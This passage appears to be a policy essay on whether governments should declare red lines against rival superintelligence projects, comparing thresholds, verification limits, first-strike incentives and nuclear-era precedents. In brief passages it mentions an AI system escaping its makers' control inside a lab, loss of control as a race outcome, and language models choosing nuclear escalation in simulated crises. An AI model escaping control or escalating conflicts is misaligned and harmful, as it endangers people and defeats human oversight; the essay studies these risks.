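People disagree about how much warning a red line at full automation would give. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of full automation and superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. Abecassis notes that others find a much faster process plausible, and calls a response at this stage "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Drawing the line at 90% automation would leave more time, but nobody could explain why 90% was forbidden and 85% was allowed.

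### Military use

A red line at any military use of AI would already have been crossed. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude was the first model integrated into the American military's most sensitive work. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) considered a complete ban probably infeasible because AI is so widely available and has so many civilian applications.

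AI companies have tried to draw narrower lines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he would join Anthropic in refusing to allow AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. These are conditions a supplier sets for a customer, without any threat of force, but they show where a military line might go now that general military use of AI is normal. Trump and Xi drew a similar line when they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but their agreement leaves open whether an officer who has four seconds to approve a target is taking part.

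Some military use of AI is public, especially in the United States, where reporters follow disputes over contracts. Secret use is much harder to detect, since the same model can run in an office and a command post. An army could move from translating documents to analysing intelligence and then to choosing targets, without any step that looked like the start of a new kind of use.

A red line at military use is in the wrong place to prevent superintelligence, because a system could escape its makers' control inside a civilian laboratory, or give its owner an enormous economic lead, before any military used it.

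### How the candidates compare

| Line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Incomplete? | Unverifiable? | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | No, if the counting rules are clear | Yes: better algorithms, more computation after training | Mostly, without access to logs | Weeks before the model is finished, or none |
| Data centre size | Yes | Slightly: linked sites | Yes: efficient models, smaller sites | No, for large sites | Months or years |
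| Ability shown in tests | Partly | Depends on the test | Yes: untested or later abilities | Yes, from outside | Usually none before the model exists |
| Fully automated research | No | Yes: "fully" | Partly: nearly full automation | Yes, from outside | Disputed: days to years |
| Military use | No | Yes | Yes: danger can come first | Mostly | Probably too late |

No candidate red line meets all four criteria. The size of a data centre is easy to observe but is a weak indicator of danger, and automated research, a much stronger indicator, is hard to observe.

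The same trade-off appeared in the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. *Red Lines and Green Lights* (Lebovic, 2016) criticises the United States and its allies for preferring tangible indicators and paying too little attention to the other side's goals. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, objects more fundamentally that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that countries can count and cap. But it lists compute, chip factories and energy among the inputs that countries are really competing over, and these are physical things that an outsider can count. A large new data centre could therefore give a government reason to investigate further, even if it would be a poor reason to attack.

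### Whether governments could see enough

In MIRI's critique of MAIM, Abecassis sets three tests for a red line: the rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the other side can monitor it, and the two sides can communicate it clearly. He thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a red line that meets all three.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give governments leverage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. Abecassis considers this circular because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but will get them only if the threat already works. To avoid this, the government would have to threaten something it can see without inspections, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist it as blackmail.

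Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and that the work is spread over many laboratories. At least a dozen in the United States alone are developing frontier models. Chinese intelligence may find the task easier, because American laboratories have lax security and China watches its own companies closely, though the Americans can study the models that Chinese firms release openly. Each government would also have a reason to spread false information to make its programme look less advanced. Spying to check a rival's progress also looks the same as spying to steal its methods.

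Both countries have good reason to want better security, but it would make it harder for each to monitor the other. Barnett and Scher observe that a system of mutual threats requires laboratories secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Companies seem unlikely to aim for that level of security.

The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* names "threshold observability" as one of the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The article questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

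Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would still be frightened and badly informed, and would have no agreed steps of escalation before a major attack. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use imprecise words like "reasonable". "AGI" would be too vague a threshold, in their view, but governments could begin with a rough line and use continuing talks to explain how they would respond to specific developments. If talks failed, a government could use a small act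 of sabotage to signal that its rival had gone too far.

A red line can be somewhat vague and still deter. A threat to retaliate for an attack on the power grid, for example, can leave unclear how much damage would bring retaliation. But the grid is a poor comparison for automated AI research, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a government might not know that a rival had automated its research. Courts also interpret vague terms such as "reasonable", but they hear evidence from both sides before deciding, whereas a president would have only one side's intelligence and perhaps a few days.

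Their best answer to Abecassis is that monitoring built for one purpose can serve another. If governments got inspections for any reason, they could also use them to enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. This doesn't explain how governments would get the first inspection.

### Proving that nothing is happening

A rival that respected the line might want to prove it. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from the history of arms control about how hard that would be.

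In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while Khrushchev offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should tolerate, not seismological findings. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

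Daley first warns, drawing on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, that giving one side enough access to reassure it exposes the other. Missile silos were fairly easy to verify because they were large, fixed and had only one use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may reveal trade secrets. An AI cluster is as easy to see as a silo, but it has many uses, like a fermenter. To check that a training run was below a limit, an inspector might have to learn how the chips were connected, where the bottlenecks were and which sites did secret government work.

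Better monitoring technology only partly helps in observing a red line, because software that can detect a forbidden training run from power and chip data can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Future software might also extract sensitive information from records that look harmless today. A laboratory may therefore share less data as monitoring improves.

The third warning, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, is that science can't settle how much checking is enough. During the test-ban debate, engineers knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed that such cheating was possible, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be. Similarly, critics of any limit on AI could always describe another way to hide a training run.

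These problems make one another worse. Fear of spying limits access, and limited access leaves doubts that lead to demands for more access. Daley concludes that "we will not prove the negative", and that the realistic aim is to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

Daley writes about monitoring that both governments have accepted. A government that declares a red line on its own starts with only what its satellites and spies can find. Its rival could obey the line completely and still be unable to show it without giving away secrets.

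### What a false alarm rate does to a threat

Suppose an intelligence service reports once a month on whether a rival has crossed a red line. A crossing occurs in 2% of months. The service detects 90% of crossings and gives a false alarm in 5% of months without one.

In 1,000 months there would be 20 with a crossing, and the service would catch 18 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 49 of the 980 quiet months. Only 18 of its 67 alarms would be real:

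(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) ≈ 0.27.

If a government struck at every alarm, almost three in four of its strikes would hit a compliant rival. A rival that complied for a year would still have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of being attacked over a false alarm, so the red line would give it very little assurance that complying would keep it safe.

Successful deterrence makes alarms even less reliable. If the threat cut crossings from 2% of months to 0.5%, the service would raise almost as many false alarms as before, and only about 8% of all alarms would be real.

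Requiring a second source to confirm each alarm would make alarms much more reliable if the two sources' mistakes were independent. With the original figures, about 87% of confirmed alarms would be real, though the service would miss 19% of crossings instead of 10%. But real sources often make the same mistake. A stockpile of chips meant for a cloud service would mislead both analysts reading customs records and analysts studying satellite photographs. Confirmation also takes time, and Daley warns that detecting a forbidden run after the laboratory has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

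Even a government that fully intended to enforce its red line should hesitate to strike after a single alarm. If it would lose 50 by letting a real crossing pass and 30 by striking, it should strike only when it is at least 60% sure the crossing is real. At 27% confidence, it would lose only about 13 on average by doing nothing. A rival that understood this would not believe a threat to strike on detection. But a government that expected to lose 1,000 from a real crossing should strike at any confidence above 3%, so the governments most afraid of superintelligence would also be the most likely to bomb a laboratory that had stayed within the line.

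## How a declared red line could provoke a first strike

Suppose the United States declares a red line at 100,000 chips for automated AI research, and Beijing believes the threat. Beijing might order its laboratories to stop there, as the argument for clarity predicts. But the declaration could also lead to war in at least five ways:

1. China expects an attack and strikes first.
2. Chinese laboratories rush to get past the line before the United States can carry out its threat.
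3. China hides or disperses its AI work, and Washington assumes the worst about what it can no longer see.
4. A laboratory crosses the line, and the president attacks mainly because the United States has said that it would.
5. One of the governments mistakes something harmless for a crossing or an attack.

These can combine. If China hides its laboratories, for example, American spies are more likely to raise a false alarm about them.

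### Fear of a surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a man who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he can see that the man is frightened. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

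Suppose a government would lose 20 units by striking first, 60 by being struck, and nothing if there is peace. If *p* is the chance that the other side will strike, the government loses 60*p* on average by waiting. It therefore strikes first once it thinks *p* is above one third, where 60*p* exceeds 20, even if it wants nothing from its rival.

A small increase in fear can set off a much larger one. Suppose two rival countries each have one of 100 equally likely governments, and neither knows which one the other has. Eight of the 100 would attack whatever happened. Another 25 are nervous and would attack if they put the chance of being struck above 10%, 25 more would attack if they put it above one third, and 42 would never strike first. Each country faces an 8% chance of being attacked, which is too low to make even the nervous governments attack.

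Now suppose that a threatening speech turns four of the peaceful governments into certain attackers. The chance of an attack rises to 12%, so the nervous governments attack as well. That makes 37%, which is enough to bring in the next 25, and the chance of an attack ends up at 62%. The speech changed the minds of only four governments directly. (If the nervous ones had been willing to tolerate a 15% risk, the chance would have stayed at 12%.)

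Schelling was writing about nuclear weapons, where a first strike can destroy the weapons the other side would have used. China could not save its data centres by bombing American ones. It would have to disable the bombers, submarines and hackers that threatened them, which would be much harder. But if China expected to lose its own AI programme, it might still attack American data centres to stop the United States from going on to superintelligence alone.

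In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash write that a state is most likely to attack if it expects a large shift in power that would leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and if it thinks force is a cost-effective way to avoid its decline (quoted in the newsletter Import AI). They add that AGI creates this pressure only if leaders believe it will transform the balance of power.

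A declared red line could make two of these conditions worse. A government that threatens to bomb its rival's laboratories looks more hostile, and it also tells the rival that it considers AI worth a war.

### When stopping is better than striking

The threatened government's third choice is to stop its programme. Suppose that stopping means a loss of 10 in progress and leaves a chance *s* that the rival will attack or dominate it anyway, for a further loss of 60. The average loss from stopping is then 10 + 60*s*, which is less than the loss of 20 from striking first only if *s* is below one sixth.

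| Chance of an attack if it carries on | Chance of attack or domination if it stops | Cost of carrying on | Cost of stopping | Cost of striking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 9 | 13 | 20 | Carry on |
| 50% | 5% | 30 | 13 | 20 | Stop |
| 15% | 25% | 9 | 25 | 20 | Carry on |
| 50% | 25% | 30 | 25 | 20 | Strike first |

A believable declaration raises the figure in the first column, say from 15% to 50%. A rival that would otherwise have carried on with its AI development will then stop if it trusts the assurance that comes with the declaration. If it doesn't trust the assurance, it will strike first, so making the threat more credible makes war more likely.

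The argument for clarity also depended on *s*, since a rival that expects trouble even if it complies has less reason to comply. Supporters and critics of red lines can therefore agree about how threats work but disagree about what a red line would do, because they differ over whether Beijing would believe an American promise to leave it alone if it complied.

It would have good reason not to. The line in the example applies only to Chinese laboratories, so if China obeyed it, China would fall further behind while American laboratories carried on. A president also could not promise that a later one would not exploit the lead, which is the commitment problem again. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that Amodei has publicly called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Beijing would probably take such statements more seriously than a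 promise not to attack.

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, as advocates of an American race to build it assume. They conclude that neither the United States nor its rival should want to race. Each would prefer that both held back, but will race if it expects the other to. They call this a *trust dilemma* and illustrate it with payoffs. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

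If *q* is the chance that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. A country should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Peace is this easy partly because the payoff for holding back while the rival races is 0, a mild penalty for being left behind by a rival that can now impose its will on the world. The paper treats that as one of the worst outcomes for a state.

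If the penalty for being left behind is −50 instead, the country has to be 86% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Katzke and Futerman would add that a race could itself end in war or loss of control. If a race between the two countries is scored at −40, nearly as bad as being left behind, the required confidence falls to 56%, which is still a lot to expect from a government that has just been threatened with bombing.

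### Whether nuclear weapons would prevent a first strike

One objection is that China would not dare to attack the United States first, because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Wildeford thinks even a country that had fallen behind in AI could probably keep a credible nuclear deterrent.

In the example, if retaliation made the loss from striking first 55 instead of 20, a government would strike only if it was more than 92% sure of being struck. It would also prefer stopping to striking unless it thought it had more than a 75% chance of being attacked or dominated even if it stopped. Even a fairly weak assurance would then be enough to make it prefer stopping.

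Katzke and Futerman doubt that nuclear retaliation would be so certain. A rival might think it could keep a war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so it might not use nuclear weapons in response. If such an attack carried a loss of 9 in itself and a one-in-five chance of retaliation that added another 55, the expected loss would be 9 + 0.2 × 55 = 20, and the government would be in the same position as at the start.

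Katzke and Futerman also observe that the rival would have to act before the superintelligence existed. If the rival could still deter the United States afterwards, superintelligence would not have given the United States a decisive advantage, and the rival would have had no need to attack. China has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, but this wouldn't rule out a conventional strike. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the option of a non-nuclear attack makes a first strike more likely, because such an attack seems less likely to bring full-scale retaliation.

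A supporter of red lines can't rely too heavily on nuclear weapons to deter a Chinese first strike. If the fear of nuclear retaliation would stop China from attacking American bombers or data centres, it should also stop the United States from attacking Chinese data centres, and then China has little reason to believe the red line. If the United States could carry out a limited strike without nuclear retaliation, China might think it could too.

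Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM in 2025. Mazarr later developed the argument alone in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because each side constantly threatens to strike first instead of relying on its ability to retaliate. He admits that both superpowers looked for ways to disarm each other during the Cold War, but he thinks their leaders always understood that large nuclear strikes would be futile.

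### Getting past the line first

A threatened country may see speeding up as less dangerous than fighting. If it reached superintelligence before the attack came, it might be able to block the attack. Mazarr argues that this would let the faster side nullify its rival's threat, so the threat probably wouldn't stop AI progress.

Suppose a laboratory normally needs nine months after crossing the red line to build a system that could protect it from attack, and Washington needs six months to notice the crossing, check the evidence and attack. The threat can work, because the attack would come three months before the laboratory was safe. But if the laboratory doubled its speed, it would need only four and a half months and would be safe before Washington could attack.

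The rival could speed up its AI development by taking chips away from customers, and perhaps by skipping safety tests. Washington could respond by drawing the line earlier or by attacking after two months instead of six. Either way, it would have weaker evidence that the laboratory was doing anything dangerous. Each government's actions would give the other more reason to believe its worst fears.

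A government might accept considerable danger from its own system to win. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it thinks only about national survival, it will go ahead. Beijing could reason the same way, and an American red line might well raise its estimate of the danger from the United States.

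Mazarr's view of AI progress weakens his argument about racing. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with no single moment when one country could disarm the others. If he is right, a laboratory that raced past the red line would gain little protection, and Washington would have less reason to draw the line. The danger of such a race is greatest if advocates of force are right that a few months could decide the outcome.

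### Hiding the work

A country that expects an attack has good reason to put its chips where the attacker can't find or reach them. If it used three sites and American intelligence had an 80% chance of finding each, the United States would have about an even chance of finding all three (0.8³ = 0.51). With ten sites, the chance would fall to 11%. These figures assume that finding one site doesn't help with finding the others. That is optimistic for the defender, because ten sites that train one model need fast links between them, which could lead the attacker from one site to the next.

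Washington would see that each new site made a successful attack less likely. If it thought it would eventually have to strike, it would do better to strike before the work was finished. So the laboratory's attempt to protect itself could lead Washington to attack sooner, even if the laboratory was still below the red line.

Mazarr recommends many of the same precautions for American AI, including concealment, dispersal, stronger buildings and active defences, so that nobody could successfully attack it. This fits Mazarr's view that protected forces made both sides safer during the Cold War. But missiles in hidden silos or submarines only had to survive, whereas a hidden laboratory could be getting closer to superintelligence every week. A government that feared domination might accept that it could no longer stop its rival and concentrate on deterring it, but this would not help if the government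 feared loss of control, because nobody can deter a laboratory accident.

Strict security against spies could also increase the risk of war, even if it succeeded in protecting the model. Katzke and Futerman expect that it would push a country to concentrate its project in one place, and so make it easier to destroy in a single attack. A rival also has less reason to attack if its spies can steal enough for it to keep up.

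### Attacking to keep a promise

A president may attack because of the red line itself, judging that backing down would be worse. Evidence on audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for making an empty threat, suggests that they are probably too small to cause a nuclear war by themselves. They matter more if the president expects a limited attack, such as a cyberattack that shuts down one data centre, to go unpunished.

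A government may lose the option of sabotage after it has declared a red line. *Against racing to AGI* warned that successful defences against sabotage could leave missiles as the only option. A president who drew a red line in 2027, expecting to enforce it with cyberattacks, could pass it on to a successor who could enforce it only by bombing China.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that this could happen even if sabotage were still possible in some cases. One country might lack the skill to carry it out, or a cyberattack might work but do too little damage to a project that everyone feared. The red line would then be most dangerous for the country with the weakest hackers, because that country would run out of mild responses first.

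The RAND analysts also doubt that missiles would be enough. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Even hitting the several dozen sites in the delay model would take a large air campaign. A president who felt obliged to enforce the line might order a small strike that did little, then face pressure to launch a larger one.

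Some of the people involved might not know about the line, or might not take it seriously. *Against racing to AGI* quotes a phrase from the history of nuclear weapons: there is always someone "who doesn't get the word". The paper argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers on both sides already believe in it. If an engineer who thought the threat was nonsense started a training run larger than the line allowed, an American president would have to guess whether Beijing had ordered it.

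### False alarms on both sides

In the earlier example, an intelligence service watched for crossings of the red line, and most of its alarms could be false. The threatened country has a similar problem, because it has to watch for an attack.

Suppose that a Chinese laboratory is close to the line, and Beijing thinks there is a 5% chance that the United States will attack this week. American bombers then move to new bases. They would do this in 90% of the weeks in which an attack was coming and in 10% of the others, for an exercise perhaps. The chance that an attack is coming is now

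(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32,

which is just below the one third at which Beijing would strike first. If the declaration had made Beijing begin with an estimate of 10% instead of 5%, the same movement of bombers would have raised it to 50%, and Beijing would have struck. Exercises that were safe before the declaration may not be safe afterwards.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected both governments to study each other's AI programmes with near-paranoid intensity, and warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In one scenario in *Against racing to AGI*, a country starts hiding its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the best system yet and fires missiles at it.

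New AI tools might make such errors more common. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders may have to decide quickly while coping with huge streams of AI-generated data, and that third parties may deceive them. A terrorist group or a smaller country that wanted a war between the superpowers could fake evidence that one of them had crossed a red line. Rendall and colleagues also point out that secret cyberattacks might have weakened one side without its knowledge before a confrontation, so that both sides expected to win.

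In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to produce an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*). The US military quickly made plans to intercept the ship by force. The story comes from Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and relies on four people familiar with the episode (Slashdot, 2026, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*).

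Biddle's headline overstates the evidence, because stopping one ship would not necessarily have started a war. The incident also did not involve AI development, and the United States had not declared a red line about the ship. But it shows that a false report can lead to plans for military action against a nuclear power. If Washington had publicly promised to act on such a report, officials who doubted it would have had a harder time arguing for delay.

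### Evidence from games and models

No wargame or survey published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared declaring a red line on AI with staying silent. The closest evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which participants play governments and other leading actors in an AI race.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, in a simulation, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The simulation's developers have become more worried about this over time. In an explanation quoted by Katzke and Futerman, they say the country that is behind feels justified in attacking because no treaty protects other countries' independence once the leader has deployed its system.

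Players in a game are probably more willing to attack than real leaders, because they have no cities to lose. The finding also supports both sides of the argument about red lines. The losing side attacks because it has no assurance about its future, as critics of red lines would expect. But fear of the leading side's AI is enough to cause an attack, even if nobody has threatened to bomb the losing side's laboratories. A government would not remove that fear by keeping quiet about its own red lines.

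*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, uses game theory to model the race as a series of decisions by the United States and China. In the model, both countries end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' expectation of sabotage, but gives less support to their hope that sabotage would keep the peace. The result follows from the payoffs the model assumes, so it can't show how real governments would behave.

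When researchers at King's College London had language models play out international crises, the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). This is a good reason not to let a language model enforce a red line, but it is weak evidence about how human leaders would act.

### Whether silence would be safer

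Supporters of open threats say silence would not calm anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja write in AI Frontiers that we should assume Chinese analysts understand AI's strategic importance as well as American ones do. They think countries would probably threaten to sabotage dangerous projects whether or not anyone recommended it. On this view, declaring a red line adds little to the fear, and the rival at least learns what it can safely do.

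Rehman and colleagues called threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is a much better description of an attempt to dominate the world, and that threatening to stop such an attempt is self-defence. That may justify the threat, but it doesn't show that the threat is safe, because the other government may be just as convinced that it is defending itself.

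IAPS separates two claims that people often conflate when discussing MAIM. One is that threats of sabotage will stop a country from building superintelligence on its own. The other is that people should encourage such threats, because slow progress by both countries under mutual threat is the safest likely path. Someone could accept that the threats exist and still think announcing them would make matters worse.

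Leaving a red line undeclared can also provoke a first strike, because a government that knows an attack is possible but not what would trigger it can't tell where to stop to avoid one. Suppose that Beijing sees a 36% chance of an American attack at some unknown time this year. If being attacked would mean a loss of 60, waiting out the year would mean an average loss of 60 × 0.36 = 21.6, more than the loss of 20 from striking today. If Beijing knew instead that the attack could come only when a laboratory reached the line in December, it could wait until then without any risk. It would have eleven months to negotiate or stop the laboratory, though it could also use them to prepare a better first strike.

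Whether a declaration would frighten or reassure Beijing depends on how it sees the situation now. Mazarr says that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching, and expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If so, Beijing would conclude from an American threat to go to war over superintelligence that Washington sees a far greater danger, and might start the race that the threat was meant to prevent. Hu Xijin's reaction to Stokes suggests how quickly the mood in China could change.

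If Hendrycks and Khoja are right and Chinese planners already expect an attack, the United States would reveal much less by stating its conditions for attacking, and might prevent a mistake. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that threats of sabotage and an unrestrained race would each increase the risk of nuclear escalation, but that nobody can yet say which would increase it more.

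## Threats and attacks against nuclear programmes

No government has yet tested a red line on AI, but governments have threatened and attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942. That year, British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that Germany needed for its nuclear research. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen cases since 1941 of a state targeting nuclear sites or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

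It helps to ask the same five questions about each case:

1. Was the red line public?
2. Was it precise?
3. Did the target believe the threat?
4. Did the target gain anything by complying?
5. What followed?

### Iraq, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel had not publicly said what would make it attack. In 1977 it had privately proposed a joint strike to Iran, which wasn't interested until Iraq invaded it three years later. Iranian jets bombed Osirak within days of the invasion but did little damage. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced only after the 1981 raid that his country would never let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction.

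Iraq therefore had no Israeli red line to respect. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were also monitoring the reactor. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and the Security Council condemned it. But Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not go to war with Israel.

Historians disagree about whether the raid on Osirak kept Saddam Hussein from getting nuclear weapons. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer uses Iraqi sources to argue that the raid led Iraq to start a covert weapons programme. The new programme was inefficient and had to take a slower technical route, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer adds that Iraq wanted Osirak to provide know-how for a later reactor that inspectors would not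 be watching, and did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself.

Begin believed that without Israel's 1981 raid, Saddam would have built three, four or five bombs. Defenders of the raid also point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the war that followed, later thanked the man who had commanded Israel's air force at the time of the raid for making the job easier. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges the raid a success by Israel's stated aim but arguably a strategic failure in the longer run.

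Both sides can accept that losing the reactor made Iraq's task harder and that Saddam then tried harder. But the delay proved useful largely because Saddam invaded Kuwait, and the war and inspections that followed ended the programme. Israel could not have planned on that. The raid also made Iraq's work harder to detect. Osirak was a large building that inspectors visited. In 1991, American aircraft missed some Iraqi nuclear sites partly because Washington didn't know where they were, or that they existed.

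### Syria, 2007

In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was secretly building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused, and later wrote that an attack "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September, before it was running, and made no public statement about the strike.

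Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor did not lead to war, and few leaders condemned it. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more about it. Begin's announcement in 1981 had warned all of Israel's enemies in general terms, but Israel had set no specific red line for this reactor, so Syria had no chance to avoid the attack by stopping work.

Israeli officials thought that President Bashar al-Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public. He did not retaliate, which is good evidence that silence can help contain an attack's consequences. But silence worked partly because Assad also had a secret to protect and could not complain loudly without explaining what Israel had bombed. The Chinese government would have no such reason to keep quiet about an attack on a commercial data centre.

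### China, 1963 and 1964

The Kennedy administration seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. According to Fuhrmann, the options included hitting the facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in saboteurs from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about acting together against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and China tested one the following month.

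The United States never declared a red line, so China had none to comply with or defy. No war followed, and President Nixon met Mao in Beijing less than eight years later.

China's nuclear programme is an awkward case for advocates of preventive force, because Washington feared it enough to consider war, did not attack, and then found that it could live with a nuclear-armed China. Advocates can reply that one Chinese bomb did not threaten a country that already had tens of thousands, and State Department analysts said much the same in 1964. The fear about superintelligence is that the first country to build it could disarm everyone else. If AI advantages instead turn out to be gradual and temporary, the parallel with China is much closer.

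### The Sino-Soviet crisis, 1969

The Soviet threat to China in 1969 is the case most like a confrontation over AI, because both countries had nuclear weapons. In March, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island. In August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. In September, Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with links to the KGB, wrote in a London newspaper about a possible strike on China's nuclear test site.

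Moscow never officially declared a red line, and it hinted at an attack without specifying exactly what would bring one. The hints came with a clear demand that China stop the border clashes and negotiate. Michael Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) argues that Beijing at first dismissed the danger. Beijing began to take it seriously in late August, after American officials told the press that Moscow had been asking foreign governments about a strike.

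China agreed to the talks Moscow wanted, and the Soviet Union did not attack. But the weeks before the talks were some of the most dangerous of the crisis. Chinese leaders still suspected that the arrival of the Soviet negotiators on 20 October would be cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing, and Marshal Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert.

The Soviet threats got China to negotiate but did not stop its nuclear programme, which carried on testing. They also helped push China towards the United States, so the Soviet Union soon faced two hostile powers that were cooperating. A supporter of vague threats can say that hints worked where an ultimatum might have forced one side to fight. I think the more worrying lesson is that even a successful threat came close to setting off the panic that critics of red lines describe.

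### North Korea, 1994 and after

In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors found irregularities at North Korean nuclear plants. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The following spring it unloaded spent reactor fuel from which it could have extracted enough plutonium for several bombs. William Perry, the American defence secretary, regarded extracting the plutonium as the step the United States could not allow, and later said that his government was "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

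North Korea announced that it would treat UN sanctions as an act of war, and one of its negotiators had already threatened to turn Seoul into a sea of fire. American planners wanted to send reinforcements to South Korea, but worried that the North would take them as a sign of a coming attack and strike first.

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and came back with an offer to freeze the programme. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea shut down its plutonium production and let inspectors watch. In return, the United States promised fuel oil, two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and better relations.

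North Korea benefited from complying, at least for a while, and the plutonium freeze lasted eight years, whereas the model of attacks on AI programmes predicts that bombing would gain one to five years. But the deal concentrated on plutonium, and North Korea was secretly working on enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. The United States also fell far behind on the reactors it had promised. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

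Bush then moved the US red line, warning that the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. Within months, Israel gave the United States evidence of a reactor in Syria that North Koreans had been helping to build, but the United States took no military action against North Korea.

### Iran: sabotage and the line of 2012

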